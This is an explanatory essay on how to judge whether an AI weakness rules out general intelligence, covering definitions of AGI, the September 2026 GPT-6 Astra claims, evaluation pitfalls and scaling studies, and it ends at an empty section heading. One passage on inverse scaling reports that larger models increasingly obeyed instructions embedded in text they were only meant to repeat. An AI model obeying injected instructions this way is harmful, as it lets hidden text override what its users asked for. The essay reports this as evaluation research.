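# How to tell whether an AI weakness rules out general intelligence or is only a narrow shortfall

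## What would make a weakness rule out general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad ability across cognitive tasks, at about the level of a human adult. No tighter definition is generally accepted, and people who agree about what current AI systems can do still disagree about whether any of them qualifies. Much of the disagreement is about weaknesses. Current systems do some things better than almost anyone and other things badly, and critics often cite one of these weaknesses as proof that they are not generally intelligent.

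GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has an uneven record. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) lists its scores as 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works by typing commands into a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of practical work. These percentages do not compare Astra with people, so even 41.4% might be a respectable score. Still, the two lower scores would be surprising in a person who did that well in mathematics.

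Whether a weakness in Astra rules out general intelligence depends partly on what kind of system Astra is. It is a large language model, a program that continues text by giving every possible next word or word-fragment a probability, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. It produces essays, computer code and commands to other software this way. Its abilities come from training, in which developers run the program over an enormous quantity of text while an algorithm keeps adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer or that a checker finds correct. The weights hold whatever the model retains from training, and they no longer change in ordinary use.

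A model can draw only on its weights and its context window. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's request, the conversation so far, any documents and its own working. If a fact is in neither place, the model can't use it unless the harness, the software around the model, fetches it. The harness also determines the model's tools, what it remembers between steps and how its context is managed.

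In people, mental abilities tend to go together, so a startling failure is fair evidence of a wider problem. A language model's abilities depend on what its training covered and rewarded, so it can have a jagged profile, performing like an expert on some tasks and failing at others that most adults can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, predicts that AI will continue to have this profile, sometimes showing superhuman insight and making surprising errors in the same field. If so, a single odd failure by a model may not be evidence of a wider problem.

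### The argument behind a disqualifier

Whatever their wording, people who cite a weakness to deny general intelligence are making one short argument:

- General intelligence requires ability C.
- This system lacks C.
- So this system is not generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the weakness rules out general intelligence, however strong the system is elsewhere. If either premise is false, the weakness may still be a shortfall that lowers the system's score without showing that it lacks general intelligence.

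The claim that a system lacks C can be wrong because of how the system was tested. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, tried Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the goal as well as reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same in both runs, so the 62.7% score reflected the harness as well as Astra's ability to cope with a new environment.

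Someone who plainly has general intelligence but lacks an ability shows that general intelligence doesn't require that ability. Deaf adults, for example, show that it doesn't require hearing.

Most abilities come in degrees, so the argument also fails, less obviously, if C means a different degree in each premise. Suppose C is reliability. General intelligence probably requires being right often enough to get through an ordinary day, but a language model that sometimes invents facts has only failed to be perfectly reliable. Adults aren't perfectly reliable either, so this failure doesn't rule out general intelligence. A sound argument would have to name a level of C and show that ordinary adults reach it and the model does not.

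A system's strengths settle as little about its generality as its weaknesses do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that how general a system is and how good it is are separate dimensions. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, already general. On that view, most of the weaknesses critics list concern how good a system is, not how general it is. His is a minority view, but it shows that whether a weakness rules out general intelligence depends heavily on what general intelligence "requires", and so on how it is defined.

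### Four definitions and what each one requires

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of ability tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The list leaves out motor skills, touch and economically valuable specialist know-how, because the aim is to measure mental ability rather than economic output.

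On a strict reading, every entry is a requirement. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57 overall and zero for storing long-term memories, so no improvement elsewhere could have taken it past 90. The strict reading would also exclude a deaf adult, who would fall short of 100.

François Chollet, who devised ARC Prize's tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at novel tasks (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). As a threshold for AGI, this becomes the ability to learn any skill about as efficiently as a human does, so what a system can already do matters little. Failing at a task doesn't rule out general intelligence if the system could learn the task with as much practice as a person would need. A system that learns slowly and inefficiently falls short, even if it has expert scores on everything tested so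 far. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, has a similar complaint about today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments weigh more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. Nobody can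 calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Total failure in a single 10-bit environment lowers the agent's score by at most 1/1,024, whatever that environment contains. There are no required environments and no pass mark, so under this measure a weakness can't rule out general intelligence. It can only lower the score, by an amount that depends on how many environments it affects.

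The remaining definition concerns work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said in an April 2026 interview, excerpted in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that he expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. A slightly weaker version, doing most computer-based intellectual work, is easier to defend. OpenAI's own Charter is close to it, but press accounts word the Charter's definition differently. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), gives it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) gives it as *all* such work, and The Next Web, in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), as systems generally smarter than humans. If the word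 is "all", one job that the system cannot do is enough to disqualify it, but if the word is "most", a critic has to find a weakness that affects half of that work.

The four definitions disagree about whether a model has general intelligence if it cannot process sound but otherwise matches a well-educated adult.

| Definition | Verdict on a model that cannot hear |
|---|---|
| A well-educated adult's cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Disqualifier: hearing is one of the ten abilities, so the total stops at 90 |
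| Learning any skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Disqualifier if "any skill" includes music and conversation, though puzzles of the ARC kind would not reveal it |
| Success across many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Shortfall: lower scores wherever sound carries information |
| Most computer-based intellectual work (Brockman, loosely) | Shortfall, since most such work needs no listening |

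Aguilera Briones ran a more formal test of this sort. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It was not established under definitions based on psychological profiles, learning efficiency or a ladder of capability levels, and the economic definitions could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and the models have improved a great deal since. His more lasting point is that better evidence about the systems will not make the definitions agree, because they measure different things.

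### The claims of September 2026

The launch of Astra brought this problem into the news. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Elsewhere he was vaguer. The technology writer Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* he said "most people's AGI threshold" would be crossed somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one.

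Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that AGI had arrived. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

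On 10 September the AGI Society similarly found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he was using the definition in OpenAI's Charter, though its loose paraphrase of the Charter hardly helps its case. ARC Prize, whose benchmark featured in the launch, said it was not claiming AGI.

A claim that a model has general intelligence is hard to refute if it doesn't define the term, because it sets no requirement that the model could fail. Many rebuttals have the same problem. A critic who answers "but it still makes silly mistakes" has named a weakness without saying which definition of general intelligence the model fails to meet because of it.

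### The exchange in Nature

The most careful public argument on the question is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026 by four academics from philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. It argues that AI does. It starts from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but does not adopt that idea as a definition. A reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes the reason, which is that the four academics preferred to work out the concept from actual and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles".

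According to Johnson's summary of the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues argued that general intelligence does not have to be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does, or exceed human ability. They sorted the evidence for it into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and passable conversation. Here they could cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which general intelligence cannot require, because few people ever achieve it. They judged that the leading models had already met the lower two.

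Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their replies to the usual objections. To the objection that models have no body, they answered that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. To the objection that models do not set their own goals, they answered that the Oracle of Delphi didn't either, since it only answered questions. They compared the falsehoods models state with confidence to people's false memories. To the objection that models need far more examples than a child does, they answered that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

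Each reply attacks a claim of the form "general intelligence requires C", and some are strong arguments against a single requirement. But each example removes only one trait and leaves the rest of the mind intact. Hawking could barely move, but he remembered last week, learned new things from a few examples and chose his own problems. Even if a mind can do without any one of these traits, it may not be able to do without all of them at once, and the models of February 2026 fell short on several. The alien and the oracle are also imaginary, so they only provide intuitions about what "general intelligence" means.

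Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous raised other objections. Daniel Story said that the definition shifts. He argued that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks humans do, and some of those tasks involve moving a body, then it is odd to call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Tim Maudlin argued that output alone can never establish intelligence, because an enormous look-up table could in principle return the right response to every input, and nobody would call the table intelligent. If Maudlin is right, a critic can deny that a model is intelligent without pointing to any weakness, and arguments over which failures matter are beside the point. That position is coherent, but people who bring up a model's mistakes rarely hold it.

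Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues quietly changed the meaning of AGI. The paper is a longer version of a short reply they sent to *Nature*. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that success on fixed tests was never enough. By that standard, they write, current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to frame tasks, judge results and correct mistakes. They call these limits "central rather than peripheral" because the limits directly affect reliability under uncertainty, resistance to systematic failure and transfer from one field to another.

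People and language models may reach similar results through different processes. When both rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, the models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway.

Part of the reply is already dated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, on problems some of which had stayed open only because few people had tried them. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem that many people had tried to solve. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an unreleased model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified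 it.

Calling the limits "central" raises a different problem. The reply bases this claim on what AGI used to mean, citing Legg and Hutter, but on their measure every limit in the reply lowers the score and none is decisive. The reply also appeals to Hendrycks and colleagues, a group that included Marcus, but their ten abilities cover planning without mentioning persistent goals. Forrester similarly charges that Marcus helped write one definition and then moved the debate to a harder list of his own. The limits may still be important, but showing this requires an argument that the older definitions do not supply.

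In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an essay on another letter to *Nature* about the same comment, Vannacci holds that human minds and language models are not directly comparable systems. If so, "human level" has no clear meaning for a model, and neither critics nor enthusiasts can use it as a standard.

### Four candidate rules

Chen and colleagues use examples to decide what is essential to general intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to history. Neither group gives a general rule, so people argue afresh over each new weakness. Others in the wider debate do offer rules of thumb, usually one at a time and while arguing about something else. Brockman used one in the Stratechery interview when he called it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in written notes. Four such rules are worth comparing, though they come from different authors and nobody has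 established them as a set.

- Under the scaling test, a weakness is a shortfall if it fades as models get more data, parameters (that is, more weights), training or reasoning time, and a possible disqualifier if it persists.
- Under the tools test, what matters is whether the weakness persists when the model has general-purpose tools, notes or stored memory.
- Under the breadth test, a weakness counts for more if it lowers performance on many different tasks than if it affects only a few.
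- Under the cause test, a weakness that comes from how the model is built counts for more than one that comes from its data, its training goal or its settings.

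## When does a failed test show that an ability is missing?

All four rules assume that the weakness is real. Critics have usually seen a wrong answer, which can have causes other than a missing ability. The question may have required an awkward kind of response, or the settings may have left the system too little space to work out an answer. So someone has to show that the ability is missing before anyone asks whether the weakness rules out general intelligence (here in the broad, adult-level sense).

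### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. Fluent speakers misspeak and lose the thread of long sentences, but nobody concludes that they don't know their own language. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most English speakers can't understand it when they first hear it because it overloads their working memory. When the same people can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

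Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should distinguish between what a machine does and what it is able to do, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but perhaps they just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed them puppet shows instead, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, a sign that they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Nim's failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than the babies' dropped toys, because it persisted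 after the researchers removed the physical obstacle.

Firestone proposed three ways of being equally fair to machines, each based on experiments with programs that recognise images:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a program call a cat a dog. When researchers required the changes to work through a simulated human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too.
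- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs confidently label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had picked patches that suited people. With patches picked for the programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

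One failure remained after this treatment. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were plain, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings manage similar tasks, so Firestone concluded that the difference was real. That conclusion applies to the networks tested, not to machines in general.

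Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is about knowledge, and people dispute whether a language model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this dispute by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Ideal conditions can remove obstacles, but they can't supply the ability. Otherwise a prompt that contains the answer would be ideal in one sense, and every model would be competent at everything. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classes a capability as latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it.

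### Wrong answers from a capable system

A person or an AI can fail a test of an ability they have because of auxiliary factors, which affect performance without being part of the ability. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always means lacking the ability "auxiliary oversight", and they describe three kinds of auxiliary factors in language models.

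Auxiliary task demands are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. To find out whether models track grammar, Hu and Frank asked them which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to reply 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, without asking a question. The models often did better on this direct comparison, because judging grammar is a separate skill from following it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result similarly depended on how the test was run, specifically on whether its earlier reasoning stayed available.

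It is not always clear which of a test's demands are separate from the ability being tested. Language models had matched or beaten the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. A critic could still say that anyone who reasons well by analogy should cope with a new alphabet. The way to decide is to give the models the letters' positions and see whether they then solve the puzzles.

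Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much computing a model does before it answers. A model that has to answer at once can't solve many multi-step problems, but the same model may succeed if it first writes out its working. The experimental model Huginn can repeat an internal computation a variable number of times without writing anything. In one example, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

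Mechanistic interference happens when a model has learned a sound method but another part of the network disrupts it. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method. For a while they still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered, and their scores improved only when further training removed those answers. This is probably the closest thing in a model to a human lapse. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that human failures often come from temporary conditions that experimenters can control, and doubts that badly designed tests of models are quite comparable.

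A defender of an AI system could use the three kinds of excuse to explain away any failure. An auxiliary factor should count as an explanation only when removing it makes the failure go away, or when researchers find a working method for the task inside the network.

### Right answers by an unfamiliar route

A critic can also wrongly dismiss a success by assuming that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people, however well it does. Millière and Rathkopf call this assumption mechanistic chauvinism. A model that learns a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method.

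The method does matter if it stops working on new problems. In an earlier preprint of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because the table is no help with a sum that isn't in it. Their table is more limited than Maudlin's look-up table, which by definition covers every input. Real models can fall in between. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that one group of researchers found that language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each good for a narrow pattern of numbers. The narrowness of those rules would be a reason to doubt the models' competence, even though a mere difference from how people add would not be.

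The same distinction between process and results applies to the finding of Quattrociocchi and colleagues that people and models judged news sources by different processes. That difference proves little about whether the models lack an ability. But the models also stayed confident when the evidence was thin, which is a difference in results that a critic can fairly use.

### Right answers without the ability

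The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability when it passed the test some other way. The model may have seen the question and answer in training, or the format may give the answer away. To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate while he is out, then ask where he will look for it. The story is famous, so a model can answer correctly without keeping track of what Maxi believes. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models sometimes give the same answer to a similar story in which the character knows where the object is.

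Even the wording of the correct answer can affect a model's score. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, though the effect hasn't disappeared. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. The higher scores probably didn't come from the ability that the tests were meant to measure.

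### Four checks

**Rewording** a question without changing its answer can show whether a failure depends on the wording. Jiang and Zhai gave models shuffled statements about who stood in front of whom in a queue, then asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version of each problem reworded some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right. It got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs, one of the two in 32.7%, and neither in 10.5%. So in almost a third of the pairs the outcome depended on the wording, and testing only one version would have been misleading whether the model passed or failed.

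Rewording a problem can show that a result is fragile, but not why. GPT-4.1 might have misread a statement, lost it in the long list or reasoned badly. Changing the reasoning setting helps identify the cause. On queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and reworded versions 79.2% of the time with no reasoning and 99.4% of the time at high effort. Much of the trouble was therefore a computational bottleneck. The model still did worse on reworded problems in a separate run with 2,048 people, which also changed how the problems were presented. At high effort, it got 94.0% of the originals right and 65.0% of the reworded versions.

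**Changing the answer format** can show that the original format added a demand or gave the answer away. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. Asking for a name instead would show whether the model had lost track of the order or merely leaned towards "yes". If a failure disappears in a new format, the ability was not missing. A success that disappears is harder to interpret, because either the old format gave the answer away or the new one added a demand.

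**Repeated trials** reduce the effect of luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis, because the output may be unstable, the question may be ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread the answer. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will fail one attempt in five, but it will fail five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. Showing that a model can't do something takes more trials, because even twenty failures out of twenty are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a success rate of up to 14%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates problems that a model solves reliably from those where its chance of success is practically zero, with uncertain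 cases in between. Repetition can't detect memorisation, though, because a memorised answer will be right every time.

**Matched human controls** show whether the test is as easy for people as the critic supposes. One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials and recruiting enough people who are new to the task. Researchers often skip human controls when a task looks simple, but *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* points out that many supposedly simple tasks are surprisingly hard for people. Human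 controls give the critic a fair baseline, but they don't show whether a machine reached it by memorising.

### The same-standard rule

Controls sometimes show that people fail too. Under the same-standard rule, a weakness that would not disqualify a person cannot disqualify a machine. This rule extends the earlier point about deaf adults to weaknesses that are a matter of degree.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word anthropofabulation for breaking this rule by scoring other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability. His *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. For example, few people could read the more than a thousand shuffled statements in Jiang and Zhai's longest queues and answer without taking notes, so a model's failure there is weak evidence about general intelligence.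 The degree of the weakness still matters. Probability affects people too, since they overlook typos in predictable sentences, but van Duijn and colleagues think the gap between 51% and 13% is much too large for a model that robustly understood the task.

The best objection to the rule is that a person who fails a test has other abilities that the machine may lack. Part of the objection is that the same wrong answer can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. Suppose that 95% of adults have some ability, that those who have it still get a particular question wrong 10% of the time, and that those without it always get it wrong. Of 1,000 adults, 95 will fail despite having the ability and 50 because they lack it, so someone who fails probably has it. If a new model starts with a 50% chance of having the ability, and the same error rates apply, a wrong answer lowers that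 chance to about 9%.

Starting with less confidence in the model than in a person is reasonable, because its abilities don't group together the way a person's do. Models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. So the rule should set the level of ability required, but not how much to infer from one failure. Further tests can make up for the missing background knowledge about the model. In the example, a single correct answer would show that the model has the ability, since only a system with the ability can give one.

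Critics also reply to the Hawking example that a mind may manage without one ability only because it has the others. A person with severe amnesia can still get through a conversation by relying on common sense and a lifetime of earlier learning, which a machine with the same gap may not have. A critic who argues this way is claiming that a combination of weaknesses disqualifies the machine, so the critic has to say which weaknesses and show that the machine has them all.

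## Does the weakness persist as models are scaled up?

Once researchers have shown that a model really lacks an ability, the simplest remedy is to scale up the same kind of model. In the scaling test, they keep the method fixed, increase the scale, and measure the gap between the model and ordinary adults each time. If the gap closes, the weakness was only a narrow shortfall, but if it never closes, the weakness may rule out general intelligence in the broad, adult-level sense used here.

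Many people reason this way, though few state it as a rule. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) sorts researchers by their usually unspoken view of what intelligence is. Those who see it as a single capacity tend to treat a failure as an engineering problem that more scale or data will solve. Those who see it as many separate capacities tend to treat the same failure as a fundamental mismatch. Both groups look at the same scaling curves, so a curve is unlikely to change anyone's view of intelligence, but they should be able to agree on whether a particular gap is shrinking.

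The comparison across model sizes has to measure the weakness itself, because a model's overall score can rise while the weakness stays the same. *DISSECT* (2026), a study of models that answer science questions about images, followed the InternVL3 family from 1 billion to 78 billion parameters. Accuracy in chemistry rose from 33.6% to 62.4%, but the shortfall from poor perception was 5.6 points in the smallest model and 5.7 in the largest. This is probably because the models share a vision encoder, the component that processes the image, so making the language part bigger did little for perception.

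### Three kinds of scale

Developers can scale a model in at least three ways, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) tracks separately. They can pre-train a bigger model on more text, do more reinforcement learning (RL, the later training that rewards correct answers), or let the finished model write out more reasoning before it answers.

A weakness may shrink with one kind of scaling and not with the others. If a model never stored the year a small museum opened, no amount of reasoning will recover it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added roughly the same number of points. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although other skills now fit into smaller models than they used to. The models came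 from many developers, so the comparison isn't controlled, but Li cites earlier work that found the same pattern within a single model family. By contrast, GPT-5.4's inconsistency on reworded queue problems largely disappeared with more reasoning, without any change to its weights.

Sometimes scale reduces only part of a weakness. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared several sizes of the OLMo and Gemma models. Size made almost no difference to the gap in uncertainty between professional writers and models that had only been pre-trained. Later training widened the gap, but the added gap shrank as the models grew. A critic who says that scaling won't fix a weakness should specify the kind of scaling, and perhaps the part of the weakness too.

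### Curves that fall

Most scores rise with scale. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which bigger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The organisers tested models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one task, Memo Trap, the model had to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but larger models were more likely to write "fonder".

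Some of the tasks contained an easier task that a model could do instead of the real one. When asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or *not* a type of pigeon, a small model picks at random. A bigger one has learned that beagles are dogs but ignores the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer. If that is the cause, accuracy should rise again in still bigger models as they take the "not" into account.

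In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As PaLM was scaled up, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. With one solved example in the prompt, the four falling curves became U-shaped or flat. The recovery was often weak, though, and on several tasks the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest.

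Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did in the Prompt Injection task, where models had to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them. The decline began at about 10²¹ training operations, probably because larger models were better at following instructions, including those they were meant to ignore.

These results are now dated, because they describe models from 2022 or earlier, plus a few early tests of GPT-4. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the tasks on three models that reason before answering, and varied the reasoning time.

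| Task | Models up to 2022 | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens: apply a rule of logic | In most families, small models near 100% and large ones near 0% | Near perfect | Above 98% at every reasoning length |
| Into the Unknown: pick the fact that helps answer a question | Fell below chance | Good | No change with longer reasoning |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | Zero for nearly all large models | Above zero | Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning |
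| Memo Trap: alter a famous phrase | Fell in nearly every family | Below chance, and below every GPT-3 model | o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning; Sonnet 4 did worse with it than without |

The Modus Tollens curve was misleading from the start because the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a small model that habitually said "yes" could score 100% without any logic. The larger models had not lost an ability that the small ones had. On two other tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, most of the 2025 models had nearly perfect scores, yet the 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues still uses both to illustrate inverse scaling.

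Gema and colleagues also found new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one problem, the model had to count the games in a text that mentioned a board game, a video game and some irrelevant percentages. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2 when it had no reasoning time. With a long reasoning budget, it doubled the 13% in the text and answered 26. On problems of this type, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the text contained five distractions and the model chose how long to reason.

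Several of these weaknesses went away within three years, although a falling curve looks like the worst possible result on a strict reading of the scaling test. The later models differed from the earlier ones in their training as well as their size, so the record doesn't show that scale alone fixed the weaknesses. McKenzie and colleagues blamed the training data and the training goal, and changes to those may be what helped.

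### A flat line

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) makes the clearest recent claim of a ceiling. Marín tested two families of open models, OPT in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion. On 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, the OPT models scored between 19.2% and 20.4% at every size. Their loss, which is lower when a model assigns the right answer a higher probability, fell by 31% over the same range. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concluded that scaling such models beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters helps little on tasks that depend on knowledge.

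The flat line is less informative than it looks. Scores of 19.2% and 20.4% are 48 and 51 correct answers out of 250, while blind guessing would get about 62. A steady score below chance suggests that something other than mathematical knowledge determined the answers. A model that always picked the same letter would also produce a flat line. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models started with MMLU scores of 50% and 44%, which Marín doesn't explain.

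The study also does not cover current models. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and notes that newer models are considerably more complex. He varied only model size, so his results provide little evidence about the effects of RL or reasoning time. Scores on Li's factual questions, which measure stored knowledge more directly than exam mathematics does, rise with model size over a much wider range. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score shows that the ceiling did not apply to language models in general.

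### Rising, but too slowly

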